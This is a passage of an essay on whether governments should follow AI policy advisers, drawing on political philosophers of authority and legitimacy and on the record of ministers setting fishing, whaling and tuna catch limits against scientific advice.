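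A miner could have reasonable doubts about the AI system too. Estlund objects to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes on the grounds that the educated may share biases that cancel out the benefit of their education. An AI system's training may likewise have given it a bias that nobody has yet noticed. Peter and colleagues found, for example, that training made models less inclined to recommend reforming landlords' powers. On Estlund's account, it is enough that a sensible person could suspect the system of bias against coal towns, even if the miner cannot prove it.

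This is an argument against giving the AI system a right to command, and the minister can still agree with the system. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund stresses that legitimate bosses can exist. The minister's authority comes from an election and a parliament, and she keeps it if she takes the system's advice to end the subsidy, though she has no duty to obey the system. The objection is therefore strongest against the last of the four steps, when a government gives up the power to refuse.

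### Rule by algorithm

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), extends the objection to governments that still have that power on paper. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He starts from the case for rule by experts, which Estlund set out in order to resist it:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge the legitimacy of a procedure by its outcomes.
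2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes are good.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the authority.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when an elite of knowers holds authority.

Replacing the elite with a well-informed AI system gives an argument for letting it decide the coal question. Danaher responds with an argument of his own:

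5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
7. So reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher uses "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule, and he thinks it depends on both outcomes and procedures. If only outcomes mattered, a court could torture witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedures mattered, a government could justify a disastrous policy by showing that it had treated everyone with respect while making it.

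The sixth premise is the most open to challenge. Danaher compares algocracy to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. Everyone knows the purpose is efficiency, but no worker can find anything without the software's directions. He argues that citizens need to understand more than the purpose, because a government must let the people it coerces examine the factors behind its decisions if it is to treat them as equals. A miner would need to know more than that the system had "minimised the cost of reaching the climate target". Trade secrets, rules that no programmer wrote and layers of interacting software make those factors hard to examine. If experts explained the system to everyone else, citizens would depend on the experts instead.

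Danaher was writing about systems that produced scores and predictions, such as lists of likely tax evaders. Current language models can write out a case for closing the mines and answer a miner's questions about it for as long as he likes. That case may not match the process that produced the recommendation, but parliament can still judge it on its merits by checking whether the mines need the subsidy and whether the jobs forecast is sensible. Danaher's premise is therefore much stronger for a system that decides which families get a grant than for one that publishes a proposal and its reasons for parliament to debate.

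Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, raises a different objection to the argument. Volkov argues that secrecy makes human rulers illegitimate because it leads them to violate the public's rights and their own obligations, and that algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the same sense. But the minister does have them. She owes the miners a reason for taking away their livelihoods, and the system's recommendation does not count as one.

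Danaher does not conclude that governments should stop using algorithms, which can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He expects societies to trade some understanding for these gains, and is pessimistic about finding a way to keep both.

### Raz and the benefits of obedience

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority favours the AI system more. He argued that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by accepting their orders as binding than by working out what to do yourself. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) illustrates this with a sick man who knows nothing about medicine and does better by following his doctor. A sick doctor has no reason to obey his mother's folk remedies, but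 he may have reason to obey another doctor who knows slightly less than he does, because his illness clouds his judgment. On Raz's account, an authority's order replaces some of your own reasons, so you don't weigh it alongside them.

The minister already has reasons to cut emissions and to treat the miners decently. If the system weighs these better than she does, Raz's test appears to require her to follow the whole plan. The test applies especially well when following the advice would mean losing privilege or power. Like the sick doctor, a minister whose party needs the coal region's votes may judge the case worse than an adviser with nothing at stake.

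A minister must first be able to pick out a good adviser. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that following an expert helps only if you are better at recognising the expert than at answering the question. Suppose the minister makes the right decision 60 percent of the time on her own and can choose among three AI systems, one that is right 90 percent of the time and two that are right 50 percent of the time. If she chooses one at random and obeys it, she will be right about 63 percent of the time, only slightly more often than on her own. If she has an 80 percent chance of choosing the best one, she will be right 82 percent of the time.

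She can improve her chances with forecasts by comparing last year's predictions with what happened. Viehoff notes that people who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. But on questions of fairness, such as what the miners deserve, she can only compare an adviser's answers with her own considered view. A miner and a tenant in a cold flat would do the same and choose different advisers, so no single adviser would have authority over both.

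Raz's second condition, which *The Service Conception* calls the independence condition, is that obedience is justified only where acting correctly matters more than deciding for yourself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than accept a better match from an expert. People can dispute whether a country's treatment of its coal towns is a choice of that kind, but Hershovitz thinks democratic decisions generally are, to some extent. Citizens object to decisions made behind closed doors even when the decisions are good. Stephen Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. You might retire richer if you obeyed a financial adviser, but that would not entitle the adviser to give you orders.

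A superintelligent adviser would make some of these problems worse. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Raz's test assumes people can assess an authority's record, which they may be unable to do if its abilities far exceed theirs. Rost also applies Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent machine would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

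### The case for a green Leviathan

Some environmentalists would say that this pays too much attention to the miners. The British scientist James Lovelock told *The Guardian* in 2010 that climate change might be as severe as a war, and that it might be necessary to "put democracy on hold for a while". David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith argued for rule by trained experts in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007). In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022), Ross Mittiga argued more cautiously that a government's first duty is to keep people safe, and that even a democratic government can lose its right to rule if it fails to do so. For a similar reason, many people accepted severe limits on their freedom during the Covid-19 pandemic.

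The best argument on this side uses Danaher's fifth premise, that legitimate decisions must allow people to take part. The people whom the mines' emissions will harm most live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote in the minister's country. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses another argument, Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund that people have a right not to have incompetent decisions imposed on them, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that listens to the evidence. This argument does not require experts to have any special right to rule. A family that loses its house to a flood in 2070 could complain that voters had ignored the evidence in 2026.

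Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, responds to this kind of argument in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021). The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which argued that people should escape constant danger by submitting to a sovereign with almost unlimited power. Coeckelbergh rejects the idea of such a sovereign using AI to save the planet. He also rejects the libertarian view that climate rules are simply attacks on freedom. To him, freedom is the ability to live well, which depends on other people and a habitable planet, so rules that protect the climate can increase freedom. He would use AI to bring more people into common decisions and to give more weight to the interests of other living things.

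This is a good reply to anyone who thinks strong climate policy requires a dictator, but it is less useful to a minister whose government has consulted everyone and still faces defeat if it closes the mines.

The practical objections to a green Leviathan seem stronger. Emergency powers are safest when they are short-lived, which is why a Roman dictator normally served no more than six months. But replacing a country's energy system takes decades. A ruler with such powers could also drop the climate goal at any time.

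### Who should bear the loss

The political theorist Henrik Sætra defends a milder arrangement in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He imagines an AI system that can make better policy than people, and considers several political objections. People may need to take part in politics to live fully, and a government may need their participation to be legitimate. Other objections are that machines are not moral beings and that people may find them hard to understand or hold to account. Sætra concludes that none of these objections is decisive as long as people choose society's direction and basic goals, and can still control the system and replace it if it fails.

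The difficulty is how much those basic goals leave undecided. Suppose parliament orders the system to close the coal mines and treat everyone fairly. Here are three ways to spend the 400 million euros a year over the next ten years:

| Plan | Each miner receives | Poor households receive |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's plan | 50,000 euros a year for two years | 500 euros a year for 800,000 households, in the other eight years |
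| Miners first | 50,000 euros a year for ten years | Nothing |
| Even split | 25,000 euros a year for ten years | 500 euros a year for 400,000 households, for ten years |

All three plans close the mines on the same day and cost the same. The system can forecast what each would do to incomes, house prices and health in the region, but a forecast can't settle whether a 55-year-old miner who has worked underground all his life has a stronger claim than a hundred households with cold homes. Even Hughes (2018), who is enthusiastic about algorithms in government, calls decisions about allocating resources "inescapably political" in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*.

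Some AI theorists have suggested that a superintelligence could settle such disputes by working out what everyone would want if they knew more and thought faster. The system might then report that the miners would, on reflection, agree to its plan, which they could not check without knowing more and thinking faster themselves. Hughes compares this to the Communist Party's claim to know the true interests of workers who disagreed with it.

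Estlund and Viehoff both allow that there may be a correct answer about what the miners deserve. But they argue that people who reasonably disagree about the answer will also disagree about who knows it. People can often agree on whom to trust about matters of fact. Viehoff accepts that if citizens have democratically chosen to limit the spread of a disease, the government's chief scientist may have authority over how to do it. Britain's finance minister and the Bank of England divide decisions on inflation in a similar way.

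Climate policy involves many questions of fact. Scientists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, and economists can estimate whether the mines would survive without their subsidy. But some figures that look like facts depend on value judgments. In 2021 the United Nations climate panel estimated that the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. For an 83 percent chance, the limit was about 300 billion. Scientific evidence alone can't settle which chance to accept. The German Environment Agency's estimate of 300 euros of damage per tonne likewise counts harm to later generations for somewhat less than harm today. Counting them equally would nearly triple the figure.

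Social sustainability depends more on choice, because people disagree about how to weigh goals such as housing and health against each other. So a government could reasonably let an AI system work out how to meet an emissions target, but could leave very few social policies to it. Nearly every real plan mixes the two, as the coal plan does. An adviser could separate them by offering all three ways of spending the money and explaining who would lose under each.

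This also helps to tell principled refusals from selfish ones. If the minister rejects the system's plan and puts the miners first, the mines still close, but the burden falls on different people. If she keeps the mines open and still claims to be meeting the climate target, she can't defend that as a choice about fairness. She could openly ask parliament to abandon the target, and parliament would be within its rights to do so, though people abroad would have reason to complain. Anyone who measured only how closely she followed the system's plan would count all three as disobedience.

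The distinction is easy to abuse. A minister who wanted to protect her donors' fuel discount could call it a question of values, which it partly is. But she would then have to explain in public why haulage firms deserved the money more than families who couldn't heat their homes.

### Whether people act on beliefs about the right to rule

There is some evidence that governments and citizens care about legitimacy, so these arguments may matter in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that a state keeps order partly because many people, or at least its officials, believe it has a right to rule. When Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with rebel troops in March 1920, many senior civil servants refused to work for him, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days.

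Legitimacy here means people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule. Tom Tyler studied its effects in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), interviewing 1,575 people in Chicago and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought they ought to obey the authorities reported breaking fewer laws, and this belief mattered more than fear of punishment. The study relied on self-reports and covered everyday laws, such as those on parking and shoplifting, so it is only indirect evidence about miners losing their jobs.

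Spain is a closer case. European Union rules required unprofitable coal mines to close by the end of 2018 or repay their subsidies. In October that year the government agreed with the unions to invest 250 million euros in the mining regions and let older miners retire early. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (2024) that the governing Socialists then gained votes in coal areas relative to similar places elsewhere. The unions had little say over whether the mines would close, but they negotiated who would bear the loss. The money may explain some of the result, and nobody can tell whether the same package would have won votes if an AI system had designed it without the unions.

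Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, raises the related possibility that a society's options depend on who is choosing. If miners would cooperate with a closure they had negotiated but strike against one a machine had designed, the government might do better with the miners' plan, even if it was otherwise second-best. A sensible AI adviser would take this into account and might advise the minister to negotiate. In surveys, people tend to accept machines more readily as advisers than as decision-makers.

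It is harder to show that a government will hesitate because it doubts its mandate to follow an AI, since such doubt would be difficult to tell apart from fear of losing votes. A minister worried about voters in the coal region will probably also object that nobody elected the AI. Italy provides one partial test. The economist Mario Monti became prime minister in November 2011, during a debt crisis, without having stood for election, and his ministers were not politicians either. They did not hesitate, and within about five weeks parliament had passed their law making Italians retire later. But Monti's alliance won only about a tenth of the vote in 2013, and in 2019 a new government let many people retire earlier again.

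## Do ministers accept a scientific limit that costs them? The record of fishing quotas

Italy's pension reform happened once, in a crisis, so it is weak evidence of how governments usually treat advice that goes against their interests. Fishing limits are a better test because ministers around the North Atlantic set them every year, after scientists recommend a catch limit for each fish stock.

Scientists advise North Atlantic governments on catch limits through the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES). Its models estimate how much boats can catch while still meeting goals the governments have adopted. Ministers then agree on a total allowable catch, the yearly limit on how much of a stock boats may take. The advised and agreed limits are both published in tonnes, so anyone can compare them. When ICES advises a cut, the losers are crews, boat owners and fish processors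 in a few harbours, who are easy to identify.

Ministers setting fishing quotas receive a figure from a model that few of them could check. No AI is involved, but this is close to what an AI adviser would give them. The comparison is weaker for housing or health, where no single number sums up good policy. It is also limited because ICES publishes its advice, while a minister can question an AI system in private.

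### How ICES arrives at a number

Research ships tow nets through the same waters each year, and samplers in ports measure the catch and determine the age of the fish from rings in their ear bones. A model uses these data to estimate how many fish of each age are in the sea, how fast boats are catching them, and how many will be there next year.

ICES then applies a fixed rule, usually aimed at the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can supply year after year. In a simplified example, a stock counts as healthy above 100,000 tonnes of adult fish, and boats can then safely take 25 percent of it a year. If the forecast is 120,000 tonnes, ICES advises a catch of 30,000. If the forecast is 60,000, the rule lowers the rate in proportion, to 15 percent, and the advised catch is 9,000. The stock has halved, but the advised catch has fallen by more than two thirds. If any catch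 would leave the stock below a danger level, ICES advises zero. The deepest cuts therefore come when fish are scarcest and boats are already earning least.

For stocks with too little data, ICES uses simpler and more cautious rules. ICES gives advice for biological stocks, while ministers set limits for sea areas that often have political origins, as Gilmour and Bell (2026) explain in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*. Anyone comparing the advice with the limits therefore has to match the stocks to the sea areas first.

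### Two decades of limits above the advice

*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and Villasante, 2016) compared the European Union's fishing limits from 2001 to 2015 with scientific advice. About seven in ten limits exceeded the advice, and the average excess was 20 percent. Denmark and Britain received the most tonnes above the advice, while Spain and Portugal exceeded it by the largest percentages. Ministers negotiate the limits behind closed doors, so outsiders could not tell what each minister had pushed for.

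Carpenter's *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* is a later analysis that ran to 2019, written for the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank that campaigns against overfishing. It found that the average excess over scientific advice fell from 39 to 10 percent over the period, but ministers still set five in ten limits above the advice, down from eight in ten. A 2013 EU law requiring sustainable fishing rates for all stocks by 2020 probably helped. Some stocks also recovered, which makes the advice easier to follow. Carpenter estimates that rebuilding the rest would bring in an extra 1.6 billion euros a year, but only after years of smaller catches, and probably after the next election.

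Britain has negotiated its own catch limits since leaving the EU. Gilmour and Bell, who work for Cefas, the government's fisheries science agency, assessed 79 of the limits for 2026. They judged that 31 were in line with ICES advice and 46, or 58 percent, failed. They could not score the other two. According to their table, 26 limits, about a third of those assessed, were above the advice. The other 20 failed because boats kept catching more than ICES advised, or because countries had not agreed how to share the total.

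Some of the 26 failures are trivial. Ministers set the limit for sole in the western Channel exactly at the advised level, but they let boats take 3 percent of it, about 36 tonnes, from a neighbouring stock that already had a full limit of its own, so both limits counted as failures.

For pollack, ICES advised a total catch of no more than 3,310 tonnes, including anglers' catch. Ministers set aside 993 tonnes for anglers and gave commercial boats the remaining 2,317, so the limits matched the advice on paper. But anglers had recently been taking about 1,559 tonnes a year. The total will stay within the advice only if new rules cut the anglers' catch by more than a third, and Gilmour and Bell found no evidence that they would. If anglers carry on as before, the total will be 17 percent over. A minister who gave an AI system the hauliers' own estimate of lost jobs and then followed its advice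 would similarly be following it only on paper.

The number of British limits that passed rose from 26 in 2021 to 36 in 2024 and 2025, then fell to 31 for 2026. The fisheries minister, Angela Eagle (2025), told parliament in *Conclusion of annual negotiations for 2026 fishing opportunities* that many stocks had received lower advice or advice of zero. Of the seven limits that went from pass to fail, ministers had simply set only one, for megrim, above the advice. Three were for ling, which boats had overfished in earlier years, and three failed because of clauses like the one for sole.

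The difference between species is better evidence. Gilmour and Bell scored six cod limits in each of the seven years from 2020, and only two of the 42 scores were passes. For five plaice limits, 33 of 35 were passes. ICES tends to ask ministers to give up the most on cod. Its advice for 2027 is zero cod in the Irish Sea, the western Channel and the southern Celtic Sea, as Speare-Cole reports in *Conservationists call for end to overfishing as experts issue zero-catch advice*. For the first time, it also advises zero plaice in the Irish Sea, down from 614 tonnes. Ministers have followed the advice on that plaice limit every year since 2020, and the 2027 limit will show whether they still do when it means giving up the whole fishery.

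### The share of the advised cut

The percentage by which a limit exceeds the advice can mislead. Suppose last year's limit was 100 tonnes, scientists advise 80 and ministers set 96. The limit is 20 percent too high. If scientists advise 40 and ministers set 48, the limit is again 20 percent too high, yet ministers have made nearly all of a very painful cut. When the advice is zero, the percentage cannot be calculated at all. A better measure is the share of the advised cut that the ministers made:

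share = (old limit − new limit) ÷ (old limit − advised limit)

The share is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, in the first example and 52 ÷ 60, or 0.87, in the second. It would be 0 if ministers ignored the advice and 1 if they followed it in full.

For 2026, ICES advised a catch of zero for cod in the North Sea and neighbouring waters, because any fishing would have pushed the southernmost of three groups below its safe level. Britain, Norway and the EU agreed on 14,034 tonnes, a cut of 44 percent, according to SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea*. Because the advice was zero, they made 44 percent of the advised cut.

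Whether that is a lot depends on what the ministers would have done without advice. Nobody outside the talks knows, but a government with no scientists would hardly have volunteered to lose nearly half its cod. The Shetland Fishermen's Association put the cost to the islands at 16 million pounds, or about 700 pounds for each of their 23,000 people. It is fair to call this partial deference to costly advice, and it counts against the view that leaders always refuse such advice. The advisers could not have made up the difference by exaggerating, as Asimov's Machines might have, because they could not advise a catch below zero.

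Ministers from the Baltic countries behaved differently in October 2026, when the EU set its Baltic limits for 2027 in Luxembourg. ICES had advised zero for western cod, eastern cod and western herring, according to PortNews. Boats have not been allowed to target these stocks for several years, so the limits cover only by-catch, the fish that crews catch by accident while after something else. The European Commission, which proposes limits to the ministers, suggested deep cuts but not zero. The ministers' decisions, as The Brussels Times and UA.News' *EU keeps Baltic cod and western herring bycatch limits unchanged* report them, compare with its proposals like this:

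| Baltic stock | Commission's proposal for 2027 | Ministers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Western cod (266 tonnes in 2026) | Cut by 88% | No change |
| Eastern cod (430 tonnes) | Cut by 51% | No change |
| Western herring (788 tonnes) | Cut by 45% | No change |
| Plaice | No change | Up 3% |
| Bothnian herring | Up 3% | Up 12% |
| Central herring | Up 49% | Up 71% |
| Gulf of Riga herring | Up 11% | Up 11% |
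| Sprat | Up 44% | Up 44% |
| Salmon (two limits) | No change | No change |

Ministers made none of the advised cut for the three stocks where scientists advised a catch of zero. They set six of the ten limits above the Commission's proposal and none below it.

Ministers raised the sprat limit in line with the scientific advice, but this is no sign of deference, because they would have been glad to raise it anyway. The decision does weaken the excuse that they doubted the science on cod. They trusted ICES enough to let boats take nearly 90,000 more tonnes of sprat, yet on the same day they were unwilling to act on its advice about a few hundred tonnes of cod.

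Ministers have cut the catch limit for western Baltic cod by 98 percent from its 2016 level of 12,720 tonnes. But they made most of that cut after the stock had collapsed, when boats had little catch left to give up.

### Cod and haddock in the same net

Fisheries ministers have a serious defence for rejecting advice to set a catch limit of zero. Cod, haddock and whiting live together in the North Sea, and trawls catch them together. Boats generally have to land what they catch and count it against their quotas, so a boat with no cod quota is supposed to stop fishing even if it has haddock quota left. If crews caught one tonne of cod with every 20 of haddock, catching the 2026 haddock limit of 108,301 tonnes would bring up about 5,400 tonnes of cod. A cod limit of zero would then close a fishery that the same scientists consider fit to continue. ICES calculates its headline advice separately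 for each stock, so ministers sometimes can't follow all of it at once.

By-catch explains a good part of why ministers set limits above scientific advice. Eagle told parliament that 18 of the limits agreed with the EU were above the advice, including by-catch allowances for badly depleted stocks. The Commission also gave by-catch as its reason for not proposing zero catch limits in the Baltic.

It explains less of the actual numbers. The new restrictions on targeting cod in the North Sea applied to the southern part, so the limit covered deliberate as well as accidental catches. The Scottish government's explanation, in Baird Maritime's *Scotland secures £540m in 2026 fishing opportunities following negotiations with coastal states*, is that ministers used the standard sustainable rate to set the catch for the two northern groups and followed the advice for the southern one. When ICES looked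 at the northern groups separately, it thought 1,280 tonnes would be sustainable. The ministers' figure was 11 times that. It seems to leave out the reduction that ICES makes for weak stocks, though ICES did project that cod numbers would grow even at the ministers' limit. When scientists publish a range of scenarios beside their recommendation, ministers can choose a different figure that is still scientifically respectable.

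In the Baltic, the Commission had the same worry about closing other fisheries, and it proposed a limit of 31 tonnes for western cod. Ministers kept the previous year's limit of 266. The Commission's figure was tight, since boats catching the whole plaice limit of nearly 11,000 tonnes could have landed only one tonne of cod for every 350 of plaice. 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r* reports that Poland, which opposed the cuts, already had 31 tonnes of its own. But the limits for western cod, eastern cod and herring all stayed the same as the previous year's, which would be a remarkable coincidence if ministers had made new estimates of how much of each their boats could not avoid catching.

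Mackerel allows a cleaner check, because crews can catch it with little else in the net, so its limit does not restrict catches of healthier stocks. The limit for 2025 was 576,958 tonnes. The advice for 2027 is 352,938 tonnes, which Local.fo describes as a rise of 102 percent, so ICES must have advised about 175,000 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70 percent from the 2025 limit. Governments set a total of about 300,000 tonnes for 2026, judging by the share that PerishableNews' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) attributes to Russia. They made about 69 percent of the advised cut, and the limit was still about 70 percent above the advice.

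### Agreeing on the total but not on the shares

The governments that fish mackerel accepted the scientific advice more readily once the recommended catch had doubled. In October 2026 the EU, Norway, Britain, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total catch for 2027 equal to ICES's figure, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. They did not agree on how to divide it. Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили* reports that they had done the same that month for blue whiting and for the herring that spawns off Norway.

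An agreed total does little to limit fishing unless governments also agree how to divide it. Six governments that accept a total of 100 and then claim 30, 25, 20, 20, 15 and 10 will together catch 120. Each can say that it follows the science and that the others are greedy. According to Baird Maritime's *North-East Atlantic coastal states reach agreement on mackerel, blue whiting and herring*, combined mackerel quotas have exceeded the scientific advice since 2010, including in years when the agreed total matched it.

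The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, estimates that boats caught about 7.5 million tonnes more mackerel, blue whiting and herring in a decade than advised, according to Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*. All the fisheries concerned have lost the Council's label, which is a real commercial penalty. 58 companies in the trade have pressed governments for a deal, so far without success.

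Governments in the regional fisheries commission have started to punish the member that claims the most. Russia set itself a mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, nearly five times the share it had in 2004. The other members voted to limit it to 1,495 tonnes in international waters and to refuse fuel to Russian boats that exceed this. Russia objected, and in November it voted against the 2027 mackerel limit, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

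Some of the overfishing therefore comes from governments that accept the scientific limit but refuse to do their part to meet it, as Barrett's reasoning about treaties predicts. An AI adviser could propose fair shares, and probably clever ones, but ICES cannot say who deserves the mackerel, and an AI would have no more authority to decide.

### When the model might be wrong

Ministers may also doubt the figure itself. One current dispute is in the Faroe Islands, where ICES advised a cod catch of 552 tonnes on the Faroe Plateau for 2027, 91 percent below its advice for 2026. Local.fo reported that boats were on course to land nearly 11,000 tonnes in 2026, so following the advice would cut the actual catch by about 95 percent.

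Some former fishermen reject the model behind the advice. They suspect that cod leave the plateau for deeper water, where the surveys miss them, and cite unusually large pebbles in the stomachs of fish they have caught. They argue that food supply affects the stock more than fishing does, and that nobody independent checks the work of ICES and the national institute. Their best point is that Faroese politicians have largely disregarded advice to make deep cuts before, and the cod came back within a year or two.

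A recovery after ministers ignored the advice doesn't prove the advice wrong, because cod numbers depend heavily on how many young fish survive each year, and the stock might have recovered further with less fishing. Good catches are also weak evidence against the advice. In Shetland the association's chair described his members' boats as "surrounded by cod". Off Newfoundland, trawlers kept finding dense shoals in the 1980s while the stock shrank, and Canada had to close the fishery in 1992, which eliminated some 30,000 jobs.

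The critics have a stronger case when they say that the forecasts are uncertain. ICES itself estimates that Faroese cod have only a 50 percent chance of recovering above the safe level by 2028 if boats take 552 tonnes, and a 55 percent chance if they take none. A minister could reasonably ask whether five percentage points justify giving up the last 552 tonnes, but that would not justify taking 11,000. Stock boundaries are also disputed. Studies suggest that sole on either side of one ICES line in the Channel are closely related, and ICES is considering whether to redraw it.

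If ministers departed from scientific advice mainly because they doubted the models, they would presumably set limits below the advice about as often as above it. They sometimes do go below, as when they raised the central Baltic herring limit by 71 percent, less than scientists would have allowed. But half of EU limits were still above the advice in 2019, after years of improvement, and on cod in particular, ministers err toward higher limits. The models themselves may also err toward allowing too much fishing. In 2024, Graham Edgar and colleagues compared assessments of 230 fisheries and found that models had tended to overestimate the size of overfished stocks, so a cautious minister who distrusted ICES would have cut cod limits further.

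Ministers would find an AI adviser easier still to doubt, because it would lack ICES's long record of forecasts.

### The whaling formula

Governments could avoid the yearly temptation by agreeing on a formula in advance and accepting whatever limit it produced. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, has had such a formula for more than thirty years.

In 1982 members of the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986, partly because scientists could not calculate safe catches with the data and methods they had. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* recounts that its scientific committee then spent more than eight years on a better method. Its core is an algorithm that calculates a catch limit from past catches, survey estimates of whale numbers and the uncertainty in those estimates. The limit is zero if a population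 is below 54 percent of its level before whaling. Scientists tested the algorithm on simulated whale populations with errors built in. They offered the commission three settings, which would leave a typical population at 60, 66 or 72 percent of its original level after a century. The commission chose 72, the most cautious.

In 1993 the International Whaling Commission declined to adopt the algorithm for setting catch limits. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired its scientific committee, resigned and said the reasons were "nothing to do with science", according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. The commission accepted the algorithm a year later, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) postponed using it until a wider scheme of inspection was complete. Talks on that scheme reached an impasse in 2006, and the commission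 has never used the algorithm to set a commercial limit.

The algorithm would very probably have allowed some whaling. Japan left the commission in 2019 and calculated its own limits with the same algorithm. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, sets out annual limits of 174 sei, 187 Bryde's and 180 minke whales. Japan used the 60 percent setting, which gives higher limits than the commission's, but the stricter setting would probably not have reduced all three to zero.

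Unlike the refusals over cod, this one came from governments that wanted a smaller catch than the formula would have allowed. Most members, led by countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, opposed whaling. Their demand for inspection was reasonable, since the Soviet Union had hidden large catches. But in 2004 some governments objected to any link between finishing the scheme and lifting the ban, which suggests that safety was no longer the obstacle. The algorithm could calculate how many whales people can safely kill, but it could not determine whether they ought to kill any. In The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a correspondent replied to Hammond by asking whether he expected a whaling minority to dominate the commission, which is a fair question about democracy.

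The International Whaling Commission has welcomed algorithms where its members agree on the aim. It allows some indigenous communities to hunt whales for food. According to its *2004 Annual Meeting* (2004), it adopted an algorithm for setting the limits on bowhead whales and then one for gray whales. Its 2018 *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* renew the limits for these hunts every six years from 2026 if an approved algorithm exists, the scientists foresee no harm and the hunters ask for no increase.

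Norway objected to the ban and so is not bound by it. It uses a version of the commission's algorithm for its minke whales, but sets it to 60 percent instead of 72, according to *Previous, current and future monitoring and management of common minke whales* (Øien, Biuw and colleagues, 2024). Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute also uses 60, according to its *Minke whale Balaenoptera acutorostrata*. The setting has scientific support, but a government that chooses its own setting is not fully bound by the formula. The formula has not restricted Norway's whalers much either. They killed 429 whales in 2025, and the 2026 quota is 1,641, according to Oceanographic's *NGOs condemn Norway's increased 2026 whaling quota*.

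### Tuna limits that a formula sets

Some tuna commissions set catch limits by formula. By 2009 southern bluefin tuna had fallen to roughly 5 percent of its unfished level, and governments cut the catch limit by 20 percent. In 2011 they adopted a procedure that calculates the limit every three years from catch rates and surveys of young fish, and that can change it by no more than 3,000 tonnes at a time. The limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 in 2024, and by 2023 the stock had recovered to about 23 percent of its unfished level. This is probably the best result of any international fishing formula. But governments made the painful cut before they adopted the formula, and up to 2026 it had never required another.

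Atlantic bluefin followed a similar path. In 2008 scientists advised catching no more than 15,000 tonnes in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, and governments set the limit at 22,000. They cut it deeply over the next two years, under the threat of an international trade ban, and the stock recovered. In 2022 they adopted a formula for setting catch limits, when it was expected to give everyone more fish. The eastern limit rose from 36,000 tonnes to about 40,600 in 2023 and about 48,000 for 2026. Eagle told parliament that Britain's bluefin quota would rise from 63 to about 231 tonnes a year.

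Formulas have been less successful in the Indian Ocean. The one for skipjack set a limit of about 470,000 tonnes a year from 2018, but governments had not divided it among themselves, and boats caught about 600,000 tonnes that year. For bigeye tuna, the formula produced a limit of 80,583 tonnes for 2024 and 2025, 15 percent below the 2021 catch. Governments adopted it and gave the main fishing countries limits of their own. Governments in this record have rarely agreed to such a cut, and keeping to a limit is harder than agreeing to it.

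Even there, the formula could not have required a cut of more than 15 percent at once. Governments tend to negotiate to soften a rule before they accept it. An EU plan caps the yearly change for hake off Spain and Portugal at 20 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*. A new formula for North Sea herring produced a limit of 328,566 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 20 percent, and Gilmour and Bell still score that limit as above the advice. If ministers asked an AI system to set a carbon tax by formula, they would probably want a similar cap, which might be worth accepting to get a rule that lasts.

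### A central bank for fish

Rainer Froese and colleagues at GEOMAR, a marine research centre in Kiel, want an independent institution, as free of political pressure as a central bank, to set catch limits instead of ministers. In *Systemic Failure of European Fisheries Management* (2025) they argue that errors at each stage of the present system add up to limits that are too high. ICES has forecast recoveries in the western Baltic that never came, the Commission has proposed more than ICES advised, and ministers have allowed more than the Commission proposed. Froese and his colleagues blame the advice as well as the ministers, so making today's ICES figures binding would not satisfy them.

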